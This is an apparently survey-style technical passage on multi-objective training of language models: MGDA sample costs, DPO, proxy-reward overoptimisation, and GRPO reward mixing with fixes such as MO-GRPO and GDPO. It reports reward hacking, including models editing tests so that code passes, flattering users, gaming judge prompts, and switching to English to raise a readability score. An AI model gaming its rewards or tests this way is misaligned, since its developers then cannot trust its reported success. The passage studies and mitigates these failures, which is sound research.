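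SDMGrad, from Xiao, Ban and Ji (2023), in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, combines double sampling with a pull towards a preferred weighted sum. If $g_0$ is that sum's gradient and $\mu$ is the strength of the pull, the method chooses weights $\lambda$ that minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i g_i + \mu g_0\Big\|^2$$

and moves along the vector inside. With $\mu = 0$ this is MGDA, and with a very large $\mu$ it is ordinary training on the weighted sum. If one gradient is zero, the method still moves along $\mu g_0$, so a single silent objective cannot stop the update. Xiao and colleagues dropped double sampling in their own reinforcement learning experiments, because it required going through every episode twice. That was a robotics benchmark. Language model training already samples many short, independent episodes per step.

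On the same benchmark of ten manipulation tasks, Fernando and colleagues reported success rates of 75% for MoCo and 83% for CAGrad. Adding MoCo's running averages to CAGrad raised its rate to 86%, a gain about as large as the standard errors. Xiao and colleagues reported 84% for SDMGrad, with a standard error of 10 points. Correcting for noise may help a little here, but these results are too uncertain to confirm it.

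### What the guarantees cost in rollouts

Training on a weighted sum with fixed positive weights also leads to a Pareto stationary point, by definition, so reaching one is a weak result for MGDA. *FERERO* (2024) notes that convergence to Pareto stationarity alone leaves MGDA's theoretical advantage over a weighted sum unclear. Any advantage has to come from following MGDA's direction during training, which in theory takes far more computation than only reaching a Pareto stationary point.

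Chen, Fernando and colleagues show the trade-off for MoDo. With the step sizes that reach stationarity fastest, $R$ falls as $T^{-1/2}$, but the distance between MoDo's average direction and the exact MGDA direction is bounded only by a constant. Other step sizes make that distance shrink, but $R$ then falls more slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$.

*Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) finds the same trade-off for policy gradients. Its method trains a critic for each task, similar in role to PPO's value model. At each update, it either uses many samples to solve for the weights or adjusts them once. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the first option needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples per task and stays close to MGDA's direction. The second needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ but may not stay close to that direction.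 Both retain an error from the critic that more samples do not remove.

The table gives the orders of magnitude for $R$ to fall to 0.1, with all constants set to one. The real constants differ between methods and could be very large, so the figures show only how steeply the requirement grows. The exponents for the constant-batch methods in supervised settings come from Xiao and colleagues' comparison.

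| Method | Batch size | Samples for stationarity | Samples if the direction must also be close to MGDA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMG, previous bound | growing | 10⁸ | no result |
| SMG, Chen's bound | growing | 10² | no result |
| MoCo | constant | 10² | 10¹⁰ |
| MoDo | constant | 10² | 10⁸ |
| SDMGrad | constant | 10² | 10⁶ |
| Wang and colleagues' actor-critic | fixed by target accuracy | 10³ | 10⁵ |

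Chen's bound requires far fewer steps than MoDo's, but the batches keep growing, so the total number of samples is of the same order. The actor-critic row is not directly comparable with the others because that analysis covers a different kind of sampling and assumes a linear critic. It also gives every task its own environment and samples, whereas in alignment one response can be scored on all the rewards, which saves rollouts but correlates the noise. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier MGDA-based actor-critic whose sample requirement does not grow with the number of objectives.

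### What DPO changes

DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, which removes several of the difficulties with sampled text. The data don't depend on the current parameters, and a full batch exists. Chen's theorem applies almost as written if the losses are smooth and the variance is bounded. If each objective has its own independently drawn preference pairs, the noise is also independent across objectives.

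Minibatch noise remains, because a batch of 64 pairs from a dataset of 100,000 gives only an estimate of each objective's gradient, and MGDA still turns unbiased estimates into a biased step. A developer could compute the exact gradients by processing the whole dataset, but one update would then take as much compute as more than 1,500 minibatch updates. Running averages and double sampling take less compute, and neither needs new text.

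Every pair has a preferred response, so ties cannot cause an exact stall. But the gradient on a pair contains the factor $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the margin by which the model already favours the preferred response. The factor is 0.5 before training and 0.007 once the margin reaches 5. An objective the model has learned well therefore has a short gradient, and MGDA moves most of the weight to it. More data does not change this, because the true gradient is short too.

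Training on a fixed dataset also risks overfitting, and following MGDA's direction may make this worse. Chen, Fernando and colleagues bound how far a solution is from Pareto stationarity on new data after training on $n$ examples. Without convexity, their bound falls as $n^{-1/6}$ if the only aim is stationarity, and as $n^{-1/10}$ if the method must also approach MGDA's direction. For a million examples, again ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.10 and 0.25 respectively. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that MGDA generalises worse.

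The responses in the pairs usually come from an earlier version of the model or from other models, so the gradients measure conflict on text that the current policy may no longer write. If no pair about the locked front door contains the locksmith response, the helpfulness and safety losses will conflict on that prompt however many times the model is trained on the data.

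## What if the objectives are learned proxies that can be gamed?

More samples make a gradient estimate less noisy, but they don't correct a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong responses. If annotators tended to pick the longer of two answers, the reward model will learn to favour length, and following even the exact gradient of its score will make answers longer. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. When training uses proxies, the classical theorems apply to the proxies rather than to the true objectives.

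### Two Pareto fronts

Each objective now has two values for any policy: the expected proxy reward $\hat J_i$, which we can measure during training, and the expected true reward $J_i$, which we can't. So there are two Pareto fronts. The proxy front contains the policies that no other policy dominates on $\hat J_1, \dots, \hat J_m$, and the true front is defined the same way for $J_1, \dots, J_m$.

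Take four candidate policies and two objectives. B pads its answers with confident detail and disclaimers, which both reward models overrate.

| Policy | Proxy helpfulness | Proxy safety | True helpfulness | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain and careful | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B, padded | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C, refuses often | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| D, always complies | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

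The proxy front consists of B, C and D, and the true front consists of A, C and D. A dominates B on the true objectives, but no weighted sum of the proxies selects A, because B dominates it on the proxies and so scores higher under any weights. Equal weights select B, whose average true score of 0.55 is tied for the lowest of the four.

A true objective can fall because of reward hacking or because it trades off against another objective. Moving from A to D is a trade-off that lowers true safety from 0.70 to 0.30, but the safety proxy falls too, so the developer can see the loss. In the move from A to B, which is reward hacking, both proxies rise while both true scores fall, and the developer can't detect this from the training record.

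MGDA offers no protection, because a step that raises every proxy is exactly what it looks for. Let $\hat g_i$ be the gradient of proxy $i$, $g_i$ the gradient of the true objective, and $e_i = \hat g_i - g_i$ the error. Let $v$ be the shortest weighted average of the proxy gradients. Each $\langle \hat g_i, v\rangle$ is at least $\|v\|^2$, so

$$\langle g_i, v\rangle = \langle \hat g_i, v\rangle - \langle e_i, v\rangle \;\ge\; \|v\|\,\big(\|v\| - \|e_i\|\big).$$

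The step is guaranteed to improve true objective $i$ only if the error is shorter than $v$. As training approaches the proxy front, $v$ shrinks to zero, so the guarantee fails before training reaches the front unless the error also shrinks.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe to optimise however the search proceeds. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

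$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The condition is symmetric, because switching back would lower the proxy and raise the true reward. In multi-objective optimisation, such a conflict between objectives is called a trade-off.

Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because the robot can only raise its proxy reward by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, which at least makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

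Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can randomise. If it cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.5 each and always cleans the kitchen, the expected proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 2. If it raises the attic's probability to 0.6 and stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1.1 and the true reward falls to 1.1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically.

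For a language model and a single prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$, so changing the response probabilities by $\delta$ changes it by $\sum_y \delta(y)\, r(y)$. Unless the proxy is a shifted and positively scaled copy of the true reward, or one of them is constant, some $\delta$ that sums to zero raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. A softmax policy gives every response a positive probability, so a small enough step along $\delta$ is always possible. Such steps remain possible even if we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. However, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards do exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically.

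The definition doesn't account for the size of the damage. In the locked door example, suppose the reward model gives the locksmith response 0.9 for helpfulness instead of 1. Moving 11 percentage points of probability away from that response, 10 to complying and 1 to refusing, raises the proxy by 0.001 and lowers true helpfulness by 0.01. The pair is hackable, but few developers would mind such a small loss. Skalse and colleagues grant that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, so how much harm optimisation does is an empirical question.

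### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

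"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies two ways of optimising against a proxy reward: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The paper measures the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

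With the initial policy's score set to zero, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues proposed it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$.

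Optimisation reached a higher gold score with larger proxies and more comparisons, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. The experiments used GPT-3 models, with another network standing in for the truth, so the constants don't transfer to current systems, but the shape of the curves has held up better.

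Gao and colleagues also analyse the simplest source of error, a proxy that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response selected for its high proxy score is only $\mathrm{Var}(X) / (\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z))$ times that score. The expected true reward still rises with the proxy score, so such noise cannot explain a true reward that eventually falls.

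When responses are selected by the sum of several proxies, noise in one proxy lowers the expected true score on every objective. Suppose two independent true rewards each have variance 1. The first has an exact proxy, and the second has a proxy with added independent noise of variance 4. The sum of the proxies then has variance 6, and a response two standard deviations above average on that sum has an expected true score of $2/\sqrt 6 = 0.82$ on each objective. If both proxies were exact, it would be $2/\sqrt 2 = 1.41$, so the first objective loses as much as the second even though its own proxy is exact.

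### Two objectives and one stopping point

If optimisation eventually does harm, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. With several objectives there may be several peaks. Suppose that best-of-$n$ sampling on a combined score gives true rewards of

$$R_1(d) = d\,(1 - 0.25d), \qquad R_2(d) = d\,(1 - 0.1d).$$

| $d$ | True reward 1 | True reward 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
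| 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.10 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

The first reward peaks at $d = 2$ and the second at $d = 5$, where the first is well below its starting value. No stopping point maximises both, so a developer has to choose a compromise between the peaks. The equally weighted sum peaks at about 2.86, but finding that point requires the true rewards, because the proxies may be rising throughout.

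The example assumes that both objectives share one path, which is a strong simplification. Different weights on the proxies would select different responses, so two policies at the same $d$ can have different true rewards. A developer could reduce the weight of the first proxy once it stops being useful, and perhaps keep most of the first reward while the second continues to rise. The numbers are also chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching $d = 2$ takes about 150 samples per prompt, but $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion, so only reinforcement learning could reach it.

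Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied two rewards at once on a small scale in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which compares the words of the generated line with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic metrics for the quality and diversity of the text instead of human ratings.

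They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded the reward value at which the evaluation score began to fall, which they call the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs, as a function of both rewards. The surface's highest point differed from the pair of proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. Correlation probably does matter, since training on one reward also moves the other, but this comparison doesn't vary the correlation, so it can't isolate its effect. The highest point was also predicted from the fitted surface, and no single run had reached it.

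Their remedy replaces fixed weights with constraints. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial model while requiring each reward's value $v_i$ to equal its proxy point $\theta_i$. The software maximises

$$v_0 + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

over the policy, where $v_0$ is the negative KL divergence, and adjusts each multiplier $\xi_i$ in proportion to $\theta_i - v_i$. A reward below its target gains weight. If it stays above its target for long enough, its multiplier becomes negative and training pushes the reward back down. An ordinary weighted sum has no mechanism for this, and neither does MGDA, because both always treat more of each reward as better.

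They report that the constraints kept each reward in the range where it was useful and improved the evaluation score. A second method searches for the proxy points within a single run by periodically querying the evaluation score. Constraining the rewards directly addresses the problem of separate peaks, but finding the targets requires a more accurate measure of quality than the rewards themselves. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model, repeating the search several times and keeping the most conservative target.

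### Objectives missing from the list

A proxy can also be accurate on everything it measures and still omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with $L$ attributes that a person values, such as the ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being of a recommender system. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

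Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute a little more and raise the proxy further. Suppose utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. If revenue stays equal to engagement, and diversity to well-being, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5, so an early check would find the proxy working well. Utility then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are 7.07 and the other two are zero.

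The second theorem guarantees unlimited loss if two conditions hold. First, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee to hold for every proxy of this kind. The first condition holds, for example, if utility and constraint are each a sum of one term per attribute, the resources used per extra unit of any attribute stay above some positive number, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

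For example, let $U = 2 - e^{-a} - e^{-b}$ with $a + b \le 0$, and start at $a = b = 0$, where utility is zero. Optimising a proxy that rewards only $a$ leads to $a = 1$, $b = -1$, where utility is −1.1, and then to $a = 3$, $b = -3$, where it is −18.1. Utility keeps falling because the gain from raising $a$ can never exceed 1, while the loss from lowering $b$ grows exponentially.

The condition that an attribute can fall far enough may not hold for language models. Accuracy cannot drop below 0%, so the loss is finite when accuracy is measured this way. The first theorem is therefore more relevant than the second. Lu and Jiang's run, which optimised only conciseness and drove accuracy to zero, is a clear example of the first theorem.

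Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that matter most in the current state. Updating guarantees improvement if the optimiser moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources. Combining the two remedies, with a suitable choice of attributes at each update, leads to the best possible state when utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

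### Rare responses and limited data

Suppose one style of answer makes up 0.1% of a reward model's training data, and the model overrates that style by 1 point but scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the training data is 0.001 points. If the policy learns to write only in that style, the average error on the policy's answers is 1 point.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas's summary of work presented at ICML in 2025, describes this problem as a mismatch between error and regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. In his example, a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in ordinary text but answers them when every space is a cat emoji, because no annotator saw responses like that. Lukas and his co-authors prove that if a bad policy's responses are rare enough in the training data, some reward model with low average error makes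 that policy optimal. If there are enough distinct bad policies, no training distribution is safe. When the data cover everything, a small enough error does guarantee safety, but the required error depends on the rarest case and is far too small to reach in practice.

This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward model could fit the data. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce one, and Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory. But having several objectives gives the policy more opportunities to exploit a reward model's errors. If each of ten reward models independently has a 5% chance of badly overrating a given rare style, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. In a weighted sum, that error can outweigh lower scores from all the others.

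The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log (pM)\}},$$

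where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square-root-logarithmic form fitted well ($R^2$ between 97% and 99%) across model sizes, label noise and methods of optimisation. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, which is crude, so the good fit is somewhat surprising.

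They advise setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. With several objectives, this leads back to the problem of separate peaks. Suppose $p$ is 0.01, and a developer has 200,000 comparisons for helpfulness but 2,000 for safety. The recommended $K$ is then about 7.6 for helpfulness and 3.0 for safety, but the single policy has only one divergence. More safety data would help, but slowly. Once the helpfulness budget has been reached, doubling the helpfulness comparisons raises the possible gain by about 4%.

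### Penalties, ensembles and worst cases

The KL penalty is the standard defence against gaming a learned proxy. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Divergence is also a poor measure of how exposed a policy is to a reward model's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy can move a long way in directions where the reward is accurate, or a short way towards a nearby exploit. Suppose 5% of responses contain a phrase that the reward model overrates by 1 point. Raising that share to 50% gains 0.45 points of proxy reward and adds 0.83 to the KL divergence, if nothing else changes. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.083 points.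 A $\beta$ large enough to prevent the exploit would also suppress real improvements on every other objective, because they all share one penalty.

An ensemble targets reward model errors directly. The developer trains several reward models for one objective and uses a cautious summary of their scores, such as the minimum. If three models score a strange response 2.1, 2.0 and 0.3, the minimum is 0.3, so optimisation is less likely to favour that response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this approach in Gao and colleagues' setting, arguing that using a much larger reward model is not always feasible. The method catches only errors on which the models disagree. If all the models learned from annotators who liked long answers, they will all score long answers too highly, and the ensemble will miss the error. With five objectives and five models each, every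 response also needs 25 scores.

Robust optimisation chooses a policy by its performance under the worst reward function consistent with what the developer knows. It builds on a definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, on the behaviour of a reference policy, is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy gives a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It is also closer to what a developer would want to know, which is whether training has made the model worse.

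Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, maximise the true reward under the least favourable reward function with that correlation. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's behaviour, and the proxy's mean there is zero, the improvement in true reward is at least

$$r\,\hat J - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat J^2},$$

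where $\hat J$ is the new policy's expected proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference. For a proxy with a normal distribution and an update that shifts its mean by $\hat J$ without changing its spread, $\chi^2 = e^{\hat J^2} - 1$. The guaranteed improvement is then:

| Shift in proxy reward | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
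| 1 | −0.08 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −4.43 | −1.27 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee no longer holds well before the proxy has risen by two standard deviations. These are worst cases, and the actual outcome could be much better. In five environments built to show reward hacking, the method had better worst-case returns than one that only penalises distance from the reference policy.

However, it needs a value for $r$, which the developer cannot compute without the true reward. With several objectives, each proxy has its own correlation $r$, and an optimistic guess for any of them undermines the guarantee for that objective. Planning for the worst reward on every objective at once would also give up gains that most proxies measure correctly.

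### Rewards that a program checks

For mathematics and code, developers replace the reward model with a program that checks the output. This removes errors such as a learned preference for a confident tone and is a large improvement where it applies, but the program checks only part of what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a guess with an invented derivation. In programming tasks, a model that can edit files can also change the tests. A program can also measure a poor proxy precisely, as Lu and Jiang's helpfulness reward did by counting words.

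Wang and colleagues' survey finds related problems with every source of reward. Models trained on human preferences become wordy and agree with users too readily, and models trained on another model's judgements learn that model's biases. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic revision to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

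Most lists of objectives mix rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct, with learned rewards for qualities it can't check, such as whether an explanation is kind. Training then tends to favour whichever scores are easiest to raise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, warns that a model can earn reward for looking like a good agent while its answers become less correct. This can happen even when each component of the reward is sound.

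### Asking for the true value

Engineers have long optimised learned objectives. When one simulation of a wing takes hours, they run it for a few designs and fit a faster model, called a surrogate, to the results. The optimiser searches the surrogate for promising designs. The engineers then simulate those designs and refit the surrogate with the results before searching again. Meta-model-assisted MGDA is one such method.

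The surrogate's errors attract the optimiser just as a reward model's do, but the next simulation exposes them. If the four policies in the first table were wing designs, the optimiser would propose B, and one simulation would return 0.50 and 0.60 instead of 0.80 and 0.75. That one simulation would be enough to correct the mistake, because A would dominate B on the updated scores. A search method can also choose designs to simulate where the surrogate is most uncertain.

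Human evaluation can play part of this role. In the simplest version, developers collect fresh ratings throughout training and stop when the ratings decline. Moskovitz and colleagues describe this approach and call it expensive. Developers can also gather new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward models, which corresponds to refitting the surrogate. This brings the rare style into the training data once the policy starts to use it.

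Pairwise comparisons give noisier and slower answers than a simulation. If a new policy truly wins 52% of comparisons against the old one, its lead over 50% reaches twice the standard error only after about 2,500 comparisons. Five objectives need five judgements on each pair, and each check covers only one version of a policy that changes at every training step.

A simulation is also far closer to the engineer's true objective than a rating is to a developer's. Annotators rate the response in front of them, and they may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant correct one for the same reasons that misled the reward model. New ratings from the same annotators would then confirm the error. Tests with known answers, expert review and tracking what users do later can catch some of what ordinary ratings miss, but these checks are available for only some objectives, and their results usually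 arrive too late to guide individual updates.

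## Can training fail when the rewards are sound but are simply added?

Suppose one reward is 1 if an answer is correct, another is 1 if it is shorter than 200 tokens, and a program checks both without error. Training on the sum can still produce a model that writes short wrong answers, because a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one and is much easier to write.

### How GRPO mixes rewards

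With several rewards, developers usually add up each response's scores and let GRPO normalise the total within the group. A reward's influence on the update then depends on how much it varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between a reward $r_i$ and the advantage $A$ in a large group:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma},$$

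where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For uncorrelated rewards this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training nearly ignores the less variable one.

Putting every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. A reward that half of the responses earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one that only 1% earn has a standard deviation of 0.1, so their correlations with the sum are again about 0.98 and 0.20. Hard objectives tend to have sparse rewards, so they start with little influence.

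Normalising the total also discards information. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the responses' advantages are −1 and +1 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that when one response earns neither reward, the other should be reinforced more strongly if it earns both than if it earns only one.

Both papers propose normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. A group of four shows the difference:

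| Response | Correct | Short | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The totals have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the first three responses get the same advantage. With separate normalisation, the correct response gets 1.73 for correctness and −1 for length, a total of 0.73, while each short one gets −0.58 and +1. Correctness, the rarer reward, now counts for more, but the two short wrong responses have a combined advantage of 0.85, which still exceeds that of the correct response.

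GDPO also normalises the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this only multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor. With equal weights, GDPO and MO-GRPO therefore differ only in the size of the update, though Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without the batch-wide normalisation.

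Normalising each reward separately cannot recover every distinction lost by adding them. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each total 1, two by earning only the first reward and one by earning only the second. If the weights are equal, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues claim the advantages are non-zero. The normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first reward and the opposite on the second, so they cancel.

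### What separate normalisation gains

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained with ordinary GRPO, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 because it wrote simple English instead of Japanese, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% after training with MO-GRPO.

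The failure also disappeared when the researchers replaced normalisation within each group with a single rescaling of each reward, using its mean and standard deviation on an earlier dataset. Repairing the reward with a penalty for text in other languages helped too, cutting such output under GRPO from 69% to 1% in translation into Chinese.

Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the models' accuracy was:

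| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO beat GRPO on all three, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. In return, GDPO cut the share of responses over the limit from at least 71% to below 7%. On four other mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in seven of twelve comparisons and GRPO in four.

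In a tool-calling test, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 81% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the reward scales suggest a simpler explanation. Without the division, advantages are much smaller when the responses in a group differ only in format than when they differ in correctness.

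Other researchers soon adopted GDPO for search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and for image prompts in *APE* (2026).

Liu and colleagues also tried to make correctness take priority. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points on the 7B model. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, but also raised the over-long share from 0.2% to 12.3%.

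### A model with an easy action and a useful one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, offer a theory of why training favours the easier reward. They consider a single prompt with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three actions:

- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary reward as well with probability $\eta$, the compatibility of the two rewards.
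- The useful action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$, the primary success rate, and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.
- The null action earns nothing.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the useful action earns the primary reward with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. The expected rewards are:

| | Easy action | Useful action |
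|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Auxiliary reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| True reward, weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.829 |

The easy action has the higher plain sum, although the true reward of the useful action is more than four times as high. Pareto optimality doesn't help, because neither action dominates the other.

The theorem covers any symmetric rule $f$ for combining the two rewards, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the result. The combined reward must never fall when either reward rises, and one success must score more than none. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's averaged dynamics drive the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting policy.

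To see why, compare the two actions' outcomes. With probability $\eta$ both earn both rewards. Otherwise the easy action earns one reward for certain, whereas the useful action earns one only with probability $\rho$. The gap in expected reward is therefore

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big),$$

which is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$ in the example. GRPO's advantage never falls when a response's own reward rises and the others stay the same, so the easy action also has the highest expected advantage.

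The easy action may still lose ground at some steps. An action's logit changes on average by $\alpha\, \pi_j m_j$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\pi_j$ the action's probability and $m_j$ its expected advantage, so the logit of a common action can grow faster than that of a rare one with a higher advantage. But advantages average to zero over the policy, so the easy action's advantage is always positive and the null action's is always negative. The null action eventually disappears, and the two remaining advantages must then have opposite signs, with the easy action's being positive.

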